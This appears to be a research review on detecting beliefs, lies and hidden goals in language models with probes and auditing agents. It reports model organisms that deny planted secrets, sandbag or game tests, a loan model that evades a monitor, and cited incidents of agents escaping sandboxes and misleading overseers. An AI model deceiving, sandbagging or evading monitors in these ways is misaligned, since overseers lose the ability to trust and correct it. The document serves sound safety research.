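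No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because it would have to check every plausible probe and every other property. Harding treats the conditions as ideals that experiments approximate, and as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition of it. If no intervention can separate two correlated properties, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

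### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether an internal representation of truth counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They also reply to sceptics who argue that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text. In their view, these sceptics confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about many things. A model might also track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

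Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know. If a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online. They cannot test it on claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although an auditor might want to know what a model believes about such claims.

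Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. If a probe indicates that a model believes Paris is in France, it should also indicate that the model disbelieves the negation of that sentence, and rephrasing the sentence should make no difference. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer would not accept both. The experiments with contrast-consistent search showed that coherence alone is not enough to establish that a probe has found beliefs.

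Uniformity means the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on geography would then reveal nothing about its beliefs about medicine.

Use means that the representation affects the model's output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain, rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the belief. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. An accurate belief can help a model inform people or mislead them, depending on whether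 the model is honest.

### Applying both accounts to a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark found a direction in LLaMA-2-13B using statements about cities and their negations. It meets Harding's information condition, since it also separates true from false statements on other subjects. There is also good evidence that the model uses it, because steering along it nearly reversed the model's judgements on an unrelated subject. But Harding also requires probes for other properties to stay almost unchanged when the model is steered. This is difficult to achieve for likelihood, because it is closely correlated with truth in the test statements.

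A test of misrepresentation would start with statements that the model labels wrongly without any interference, then check whether moving the activation along the direction corrects the labels. Making the model mislabel a statement it had labeled correctly shows that the direction can cause errors, but not that it was responsible for the errors the model already makes.

The direction meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy well, but their standards of coherence and uniformity less well. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ between affirmative and negated statements even when both are about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against coherence and uniformity. They cite the steering experiment as a test of use, but in that experiment the model was prompted directly for a truth value. A belief that Toronto is in Canada should also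 affect the model's answer about which currency to take there. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the direction represents something close to truth, but weaker evidence that it is a belief.

### A more permissive view of representation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the model can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman does not include misrepresentation as a condition. Harding does, because wrong representations should help explain a system's failures, but Yetman argues that a representation explains neither success nor failure by itself. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they align it the wrong way round, while a map that is right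 only about the highways is good enough for a driver who never leaves them.

Yetman also defends probes against the negation tests, in which truth probes failed on statements containing "not". Yetman argues that even if those probes had learned a correlate of truth, their success on the original statements showed that the activations carried correlational information about truth. Yetman compares this to the visual cortex, where neurons respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects.

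This is a sound defence of claim 1, and it shows that a probe for a correlate has still found something. But the analogy goes beyond the probe's evidence. The neurons' activity is information about objects for the brain because other brain areas use it that way, and a probe cannot show that a model's later layers do the same. The information is also only as reliable as the correlation, so a probe that detects obedience will mislead whenever obeying means saying something false. Yetman does not take a position on whether language models have beliefs.

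### Why probing for beliefs may not extend to goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. An AI system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war, although the proposition is the same. Identifying only the active concepts reveals even less than identifying the proposition, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same concepts.

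For belief-like states, researchers can often base a probe's labels on facts about the world, as they did with board positions in the Othello experiments. Chalmers points out that such facts are much harder to establish outside games and other artificial settings, and that probing does not obviously extend to goals unless researchers have independent information about what the goals are.

Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming for 70. A thermometer in the room provides labels for a probe of the represented temperature, but no measurement of the room at that moment gives the target. Somebody has to know the setting or infer it from what the thermostat does. He uses "goal" in a loose sense that does not require a mind, so the difficulty of labeling goals remains even if we set aside whether AI systems have mental states.

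Inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions about beliefs. On one common principle, a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. A model that gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine might want to cause harm, or it might want to help but have a false belief about the dose.

### Lying, deceiving and the labelling problem

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test whether a deception detector works. The authors focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

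Deception differs from lying. Under the broad definition of lying used for models, an actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" is lying, because he believes the statement is false, but he is not trying to fool the audience. Some philosophers would not call this a lie. Deception also does not require a false statement. An AI agent that has overwritten a user's report with an old draft can mislead the user by truthfully saying that the report is still in its folder.

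A deception detector's test set needs examples of deception and of honesty, and labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and intends. Smith and colleagues say that any two of beliefs, desires and actions help us infer the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. In an ordinary chat, the model's statements are also its only actions, so there is no other behaviour to compare them with.

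Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the belief. They therefore do not expect looking inside a model to settle by itself what it believes. A chess program may often play discovered attacks without any internal feature for them, because each one results from a search through possible moves. A model's deceptions might likewise have no common internal pattern for a probe to find. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require internal representations, but they recommend looking for such representations because behaviour is such limited evidence of belief in language models.

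#### Strategy or reflex

A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet. It may understand what the owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it kept whining in the same way at an owner who had clearly stopped believing it, that would suggest the second explanation.

Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to assess loan applications. One copy summarised each application, and another used the summary to decide. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or have acquired a habit of writing critically about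 some nationalities. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but say finding out would take further investigation.

The problem also affects the sleeper agents on which probes had their early success. These models may be responding to a trigger without trying to deceive anyone. If so, catching them is little evidence that the same probe could catch a model that deceives strategically.

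#### Role-play

MASK is a benchmark that tests whether models contradict facts under pressure. In one scenario, a model plays a secret service agent at a facility under the White House. According to the system prompt, there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in a reply full of stage directions about the agent's posture and adrenaline. The reply is dishonest by MASK's rules, but several explanations fit it.

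| What the model takes the situation to be | What it is trying to do | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A real conversation about a breach | Keep the President from finding out | Strategic deception |
| A piece of fiction | Write what the character would say | Role-play |
| An instruction to conceal the incident | Do as it is told | Following instructions |

The stage directions suggest fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and most models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have led the model to consider something it otherwise would not have, so the answers do not establish how it interpreted the situation when it responded to the President.

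#### A changed belief or a lie

Researchers often establish what a model believes in one context, then call it a lie when the model says otherwise in another. Von Klinski and colleagues did this in their role-play tests. The method assumes that the new prompt doesn't change the model's belief.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model. They then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. It usually still claimed to be Qwen, and it changed its answer only after long interrogation or prompts resembling jailbreaks. After MASK prompts, by contrast, the same request almost always made the model identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was better described as honest.

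They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because the effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". That is some evidence against obedience, but it doesn't rule it out. "Pretend" implies a role that can end, so an obedient model might drop the role when told to stop, yet keep following the instruction "You are Qwen". Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation, so it is hard to say how much persistence distinguishes a new belief from a consistent lie.

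### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues assess several ways to get better test cases. One is to label a transcript as deceptive if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. They consider such labels reliable, but a detector tested only on these cases might be responding to the written plan, and it could fail when the model doesn't write one. They added in 2025 that models needed written reasoning for complicated deception, but models have since become more capable without it.

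Another approach is to train a belief or goal into a model and treat it as known. For example, researchers can train a model on many documents that describe a false claim as true. The model does not always come to believe the claim, especially if it is implausible, so researchers still have to test for the belief. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer test for it by asking the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to think that the user is a woman, but never to say so, may still give different advice as a result.

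Studying agents helps because their actions can contradict their words. But natural behaviour has many possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. The evidence has grown since then. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites several incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Labelling such cases still requires ruling out simpler explanations.

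Researchers could also train a detector on simple deception and hope that it works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show that this had worked without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such evidence before halting a deployment because of a probe. They do not claim that the approach will fail.

They also propose an approach that does not require labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards successful lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so if the model with the detector wins more often, that would show the detector helps. The game has to be chosen carefully. In Werewolf, where some players have a secret role that gives them reason to lie, a detector could succeed just by recognising who has that role.

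### Testing for knowing falsehoods

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by not trying to detect intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes false. They count a model as believing something if it meets any one of three tests:

1. The preceding text contains clear evidence for it. For example, a tool reports that a program failed its tests, and the agent then says that it passed.
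2. The model says it in a neutral context, but says the opposite under a pressure that its training would be expected to make effective. The two prompts should differ only in the pressure.
3. The model does well on training data that it could predict only by internalising the fact.

A falsehood that meets the first test is contextual, and anyone can label it from the transcript. The others are introspective, and labeling them requires knowledge of the model. By this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model is mistaken about the facts and says the opposite of what it believes.

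The main advantage of contextual labels is that they are easy to produce and work for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing knowing falsehoods, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Probes trained on this data also detected some introspective falsehoods, including models' denials of goals that researchers had trained into them. The same denial was true for one model and false for another, which is evidence that the probes learned more than how to spot a contradiction in the text.

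But the error rate measures whether the labels fit the definition, and the definition settles some of Smith and colleagues' questions by stipulation. Gemini's assurance to the President meets the first test because the prompt had described the incident, even if Gemini took the scene for fiction. The second test works only if removing the pressure does not also change the belief. The third may count a trained habit of asserting something as a belief in it.

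The tests can also conflict. Under the first test, a system prompt containing "You are Qwen" is arguably clear evidence that Gemini is Qwen, but under the third, Gemini's training supports the belief that it is Gemini. Because meeting any one test is enough, Gemini could count as believing both, and either answer about its identity would then be a knowing falsehood.

These labels also fall short of identifying lies because other models or scripts wrote nearly all of the transcripts, so the probed model usually processes a false statement that it did not choose to make. A probe can learn from these transcripts how activations look when a statement contradicts what the model has read, but not what leads a model to lie.

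Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. An auditor with the same aim can therefore report that a model said something it had good evidence against, but not that it was trying to fool anyone. Such a detector may flag a model that is writing fiction and miss one that misleads by choosing which truths to tell. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch all strategic deception, but the agent with the overwritten report deceived without making a false statement.

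Follow-up questions catch some of the cases the probe would otherwise miss. The agent with the overwritten report has said nothing false, but it would be lying if it denied making unrequested changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each of an agent's steps. They then write the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores. A higher score for "No" suggests that a denial would contradict what the model represents about its own actions. The comparison does not show whether the model would have given that answer, or why it acted as it did.

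## Audit experiments on models with known secrets

An auditor who asks a model about a hidden goal usually can't check its answer. Researchers can check the answers of model organisms, because they planted the secrets in these models themselves. Probes that did well on lies a model was instructed to tell have often failed on planted secrets. Later probes have done better, but their results vary widely between secrets and depend on the scoring method.

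### What the answer key records

The answer key records what a model's trainers wanted it to do, which may differ from what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it believes this or says it only as a reflex. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute point out that the test is therefore circular, because showing that a model holds the hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can include only lies they have some way to detect, so the test may miss the lies that are hardest to detect.

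One common kind of evidence that a model knows its secret is that it reveals the secret in another context. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. The model denies having this goal unless the prompt contains a password, and the article argues that it therefore "knows" the goal. But the password could simply trigger another trained response.

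Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they appear to lie about. For three of the families, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. Taylor and colleagues, who built one of the three, wrote that their deliberately underperforming models probably do not think of themselves as underperforming. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that every user is a woman, or that every user is a man, and to deny making that assumption. Researchers can test these models with requests that depend on the user's gender without asking about it.

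Many of the organisms started from Llama-3.3-70B, which describes itself unreliably even without a planted secret. When asked about four of the AuditBench behaviours, the original model falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A confession or denial from an organism built on Llama-3.3-70B is therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

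The secret can also disappear during an audit. Basani, Tan and Li studied models that follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can decode it, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*. They report that auditing methods that fine-tune a model to reveal what it is hiding may erase the deceptive behaviour. The model then stops lying because it no longer has a secret, which makes the method appear to have worked.

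### A threshold error in an influential probe

Before researchers tested probes widely on planted secrets, the most encouraging results came from lies induced by prompts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained their main probe on facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, much as Bajwa and Poesio did with a smaller model. The tests included transcripts in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, neither of which appeared in the training data. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

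Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of the individual tokens in those replies exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

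Pooling tokens across replies can set the threshold too low. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring close to 0. The other two replies have only 5 tokens each, which all score 4 in one reply and 5 in the other. To flag 1 reply in 100, the threshold has to be between 4 and 5. But the two short replies contain only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the pooled threshold stays close to 0 and flags both. It also catches any lie that scores between 0 and 4, which the correct threshold would miss.

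The error did not affect the probe's AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes such as using a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies the probe caught.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of probe and other detectors on *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest replies from several open models. In some cases, a model lies because it was told to deceive. In others, it denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose, or denies a secret that the researchers planted. In many of these settings, the detectors' balanced accuracy was close to 50%.

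Incorrect labels may explain some of these failures. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly in neutral contexts but incorrectly when the context suggests harm. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals review the answers for Llama-3.3-70B. The reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest replies. If the reviewer was always right, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of about 0.77 in this setting. The reviewer makes mistakes, so the true limit could be higher.

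### The AI Security Institute's organisms

To get better evidence of belief, Cooney and colleagues built organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They first gave a model a prompt that described a secret and told it to reason about the secret openly but deny it in its answer. They then trained the model on the resulting replies without the prompt. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, one organism reasons that the user is female, then answers that it has no such information. They got 13 usable organisms from seven kinds of secret. They counted a denial as a lie only if the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

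Because the training data included the reasoning, the organisms might have learned to write it without believing it. Cooney and colleagues checked this on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms built on one base model used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%, compared with 49% for an earlier organism from *Liars' Bench*. Two organisms that deliberately do badly on maths questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. These results are better evidence of belief than a denial alone, but they don't show what the model believes each time it denies the secret.

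They compared the organisms with a test of lies told under instruction or pressure. The test contains about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. On these prompted lies, detectors generally did better on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector.

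Every detector that relied on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on the organisms. The table gives medians, and the prompted lies come from the organisms' base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe design, which reads the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
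| A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| A classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the 2025 design flagged only 4 percentage points more of the lies than of the honest answers. For the "did you lie?" probe, the difference was 30 points. Yet both had the same median AUROC, so they ranked lies above honest answers about equally often. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, which worked better for the "did you lie?" probe. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The choice of threshold therefore explains much of the 2025 design's fall to 0.52, but the design also became worse at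 ranking lies above honest answers.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the type of lie, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt, without training the model. The 2025 design still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so it failed on this type of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it did poorly on the gender organisms because of their training.

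A fourth detector, a language model that read the organisms' reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular, because Cooney and colleagues had chosen lies whose reasoning reveals the secret. They conclude that current detectors cannot support a confident claim that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, but might still help as one auditing tool among several. They did not train any of the organisms against a detector, so the accuracy they measured may not carry over to models trained that way.

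### FAR.AI's larger probes

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI tested seven of the Institute's organisms and got more favourable results. Their largest probe is a small transformer with about 7.6 million parameters, which reads six layers at every token of the final question and answer. They trained a separate copy for each organism on their 163,016 transcripts.

They also built an eighth organism whose secret depends on the user. When the prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. It has no such goal when the prompt marks the user as a free customer.

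In one test, this organism falsely denied having its goal, while another organism truthfully denied having the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning, so nothing in the remaining text could reveal which denials were false. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

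The two sets came from models with different weights, so some unrelated difference between the models could have shifted the scores. Tests within the Bird Labs organism make this less likely. For enterprise customers, the probe separated the organism's lies about Bird Labs from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free customers, the organism's denials of the Bird Labs goal were true, and the probe flagged only 2% of them.

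Even so, the AUROC for free customers was 0.745, whereas we would expect 0.5 if only lying affected the score. The topic of Bird Labs may raise the score slightly, or the model may retain some trace of the goal. The difference between enterprise and free customers is still large, and it comes from changing one line of the prompt.

Bird Labs was also the easiest of the eight secrets. The next table compares the largest probe with linear probes averaged over six layers, and with the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it responded truthfully. The first three columns of results are AUROCs. The last gives the share of lies the largest probe caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 2% of the same organism's honest answers.

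| Secret | Largest probe | Linear probes | Model's answer probabilities | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 25% |
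| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms on maths | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 40% |

The model's answer probabilities ranked the lies about as well as the largest probe did, and they did much better on the gender secrets. This matches Villuri and colleagues' finding that, for logic questions, much of the information a probe reads was also available in the output. In this test, an auditor with access to these probabilities might gain little from the activations.

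#### The maths organism

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have failed on the maths organism because of a problem with the labels used to score it. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas others state their secret as something they do or know. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism. When the conversation included a maths question the organism had already answered wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal unless the conversation contains an example.

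This could be right, but the probe may instead be responding to contradictions in the text. The later denial visibly contradicts the wrong answer, and the probe's training data consists mainly of statements that contradict earlier text. The organism's reasoning also reveals the secret in every denial that counts as a lie. If researchers treat a probe's failure as evidence that the model lacks the belief, no failure can count against the probe. They need evidence of the belief that does not come from the probe they are testing.

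#### Lies that nobody planted

Two of FAR.AI's other tests avoid planted secrets. In one, a model gives the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then changes it after a hint in the prompt. The researchers ask the model whether it would have given the new answer without the hint, and check whether the probe gives a higher score to a false "Yes". On seven of nine models, the largest probe caught 53% to 97% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, with a false positive rate of 0% to 7%. It was unreliable on the two smallest models.

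The other test uses politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But a language model assigned the labels by reading only the answers, so the text alone was enough to classify them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the answers that this language model classified as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. An auditor would have to deal with those too.

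### Why the two studies disagree

The Institute's best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on planted secrets, and FAR.AI's had an AUROC of 0.995 on identical denials. Much of this gap comes from the choice of metric and organism. The Institute's probe had an AUROC of 0.75. In the closest comparison that Hollinsworth and colleagues could make, FAR.AI's largest probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven organisms that both studies used, which is 0.19 higher.

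| | AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own answers about which country a city is in, followed by "did you lie?" | 163,016 transcripts of many kinds, mostly not written by the probed model |
| Probe | One layer, one token | Six layers, every token of the final exchange |
| Scoring | Activation at the answer to "did you lie?" | Activations during the denial, or the difference between scores for "Yes" and "No" |
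| Honest examples | Answers about other topics, such as the user's age | Denials of the other organisms' goals |
| Main metric | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests | Flags at most 2% of the organism's own honest answers |

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of metric. In FAR.AI's study, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies while flagging about 2% of honest answers, which is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. This is close to the Institute's 0.65, even though FAR.AI set each threshold using the same organism's honest answers, which is easier than setting it on unrelated text. For an auditor who needs few false alarms, the two studies' results are therefore closer than their abstracts suggest. For a typical planted secret, the probe still misses more denials than it catches.

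Probe capacity explains part of the 0.19 gap in AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear probes on single layers with their own data and tested them in the same comparison. The median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The difference between the best of these probes and the largest probe accounts for about 0.09 of the gap, and the difference between the worst and the largest accounts for all of it. But linear probes did almost as well as the largest probe, with medians of 0.90 and 0.91, when the researchers averaged them over six layers and used the difference between "Yes" and "No". A larger probe may therefore help mainly when researchers do not ask a follow-up question.

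The training data may explain some of the rest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on detecting sabotage by AI agents, and AUROC was still rising with more training data when they had used all of it. Adding more kinds of transcripts made little difference once the training set had 15,000 examples, so the amount of data seemed to matter more than its variety. This may not be true for planted secrets.

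The closest comparison also left the organism's reasoning in the conversation. The secret often appears explicitly in that reasoning, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the denial contradicts it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the average AUROC for the two gender organisms fell from 0.95 to 0.82. They made both changes at once, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from removing the reasoning.

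A decisive experiment would test every combination of the two training sets, the two kinds of probe and the two ways of scoring on the same transcripts. The most important test is to train FAR.AI's largest probe on the Institute's city questions. The main explanation would be the training data if the probe's AUROC stayed near 0.75, or the probe's capacity if it rose to about 0.94. Researchers should remove the written reasoning, set the thresholds on separate data, and report both AUROC and the share of lies caught.

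They would also need more organisms, since a median over seven can change a lot when one result changes. Secrets that depend on the user, like the Bird Labs goal, would be especially useful because the same model gives the same denial truthfully to some users and falsely to others.

### How much access an auditor needs

Both studies assume that the auditor can read a model's activations, which companies are often reluctant to allow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what this access adds. They used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and trained small neural networks as probes to detect instructed lies from *Liars' Bench*. They first gave the probes the text of each reply, then added a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, and then added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one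 closest to the output. They also varied the number of training transcripts and the size of the probes.

The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for a lack of access.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

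Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUROC when it had 3,000 transcripts. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping.

Some of the gain from the first layer may come from traces of the instruction to deceive, which was given to the model but not to the probe. Goyal and colleagues raise this possibility to explain the weaker results on other kinds of lie. With all the layers and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies but 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from training.

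More access did not always help the probe on these unseen kinds of lie. For wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, the AUROC was highest when the probe had only the text and word probabilities, and fell as hidden layers were added. With the most data, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Incorrect labels alone cannot explain these scores, because a perfect detector could still reach 0.77 on Llama at the error rates that Cooney and colleagues' reviewer suggested. More training data also slightly lowered the average AUROC on unseen lies whenever the probe had access to hidden layers, probably because the probe became more specialised in instructed lies.

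A company that gave an auditor the last hidden layer would therefore provide most of the benefit measured here. But this conclusion comes from small probes trained on one kind of lie. FAR.AI's probes read six layers of different models and were trained on far more varied data, so the limit may not apply to them.

### Internal tools compared with questioning

In all of these experiments, the researchers already know which statement to check with the probe. An auditor often has a harder problem, because nobody has suggested what the model might be hiding. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which investigators know that a model may have a hidden behaviour but not what it is.

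In an auditing game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), the model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score models during training. Three of four teams discovered this. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send it questions. This shows that access can help, but not how much activations contributed, since the training data could also contain clues. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues found that questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

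Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the model's secret, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that used conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools to find a hidden goal in a challenge that human teams had faced earlier. But a test on one model with one secret provides little evidence about which tools work in general.

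Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 AuditBench models to compare tools more systematically. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. Before that, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The more effective of two methods for training models not to confess reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

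The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's side of conversations, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
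| A second model writes many opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools therefore used only the model's inputs and outputs. They worked partly because the second model tried many prompts, which the investigator rarely did by itself. When the investigator had a text completion tool without this help, it didn't use the tool in two thirds of the runs.

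The five tools that used activations helped most with the easiest models. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, they changed it by less than 1 percentage point. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because it often made models admit to problems they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

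Tools that use a model's activations revealed some secrets that ordinary questioning missed. One model expressed unusual scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 when it also had features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 when it had an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the prompting tools, so access to activations was not necessary in this case.

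In other cases, the tool provided a good clue and the investigator failed to use it. One model cheats on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and did not guess the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same information, so the low success rates partly reflect Claude Haiku 4.5's ability as an investigator.

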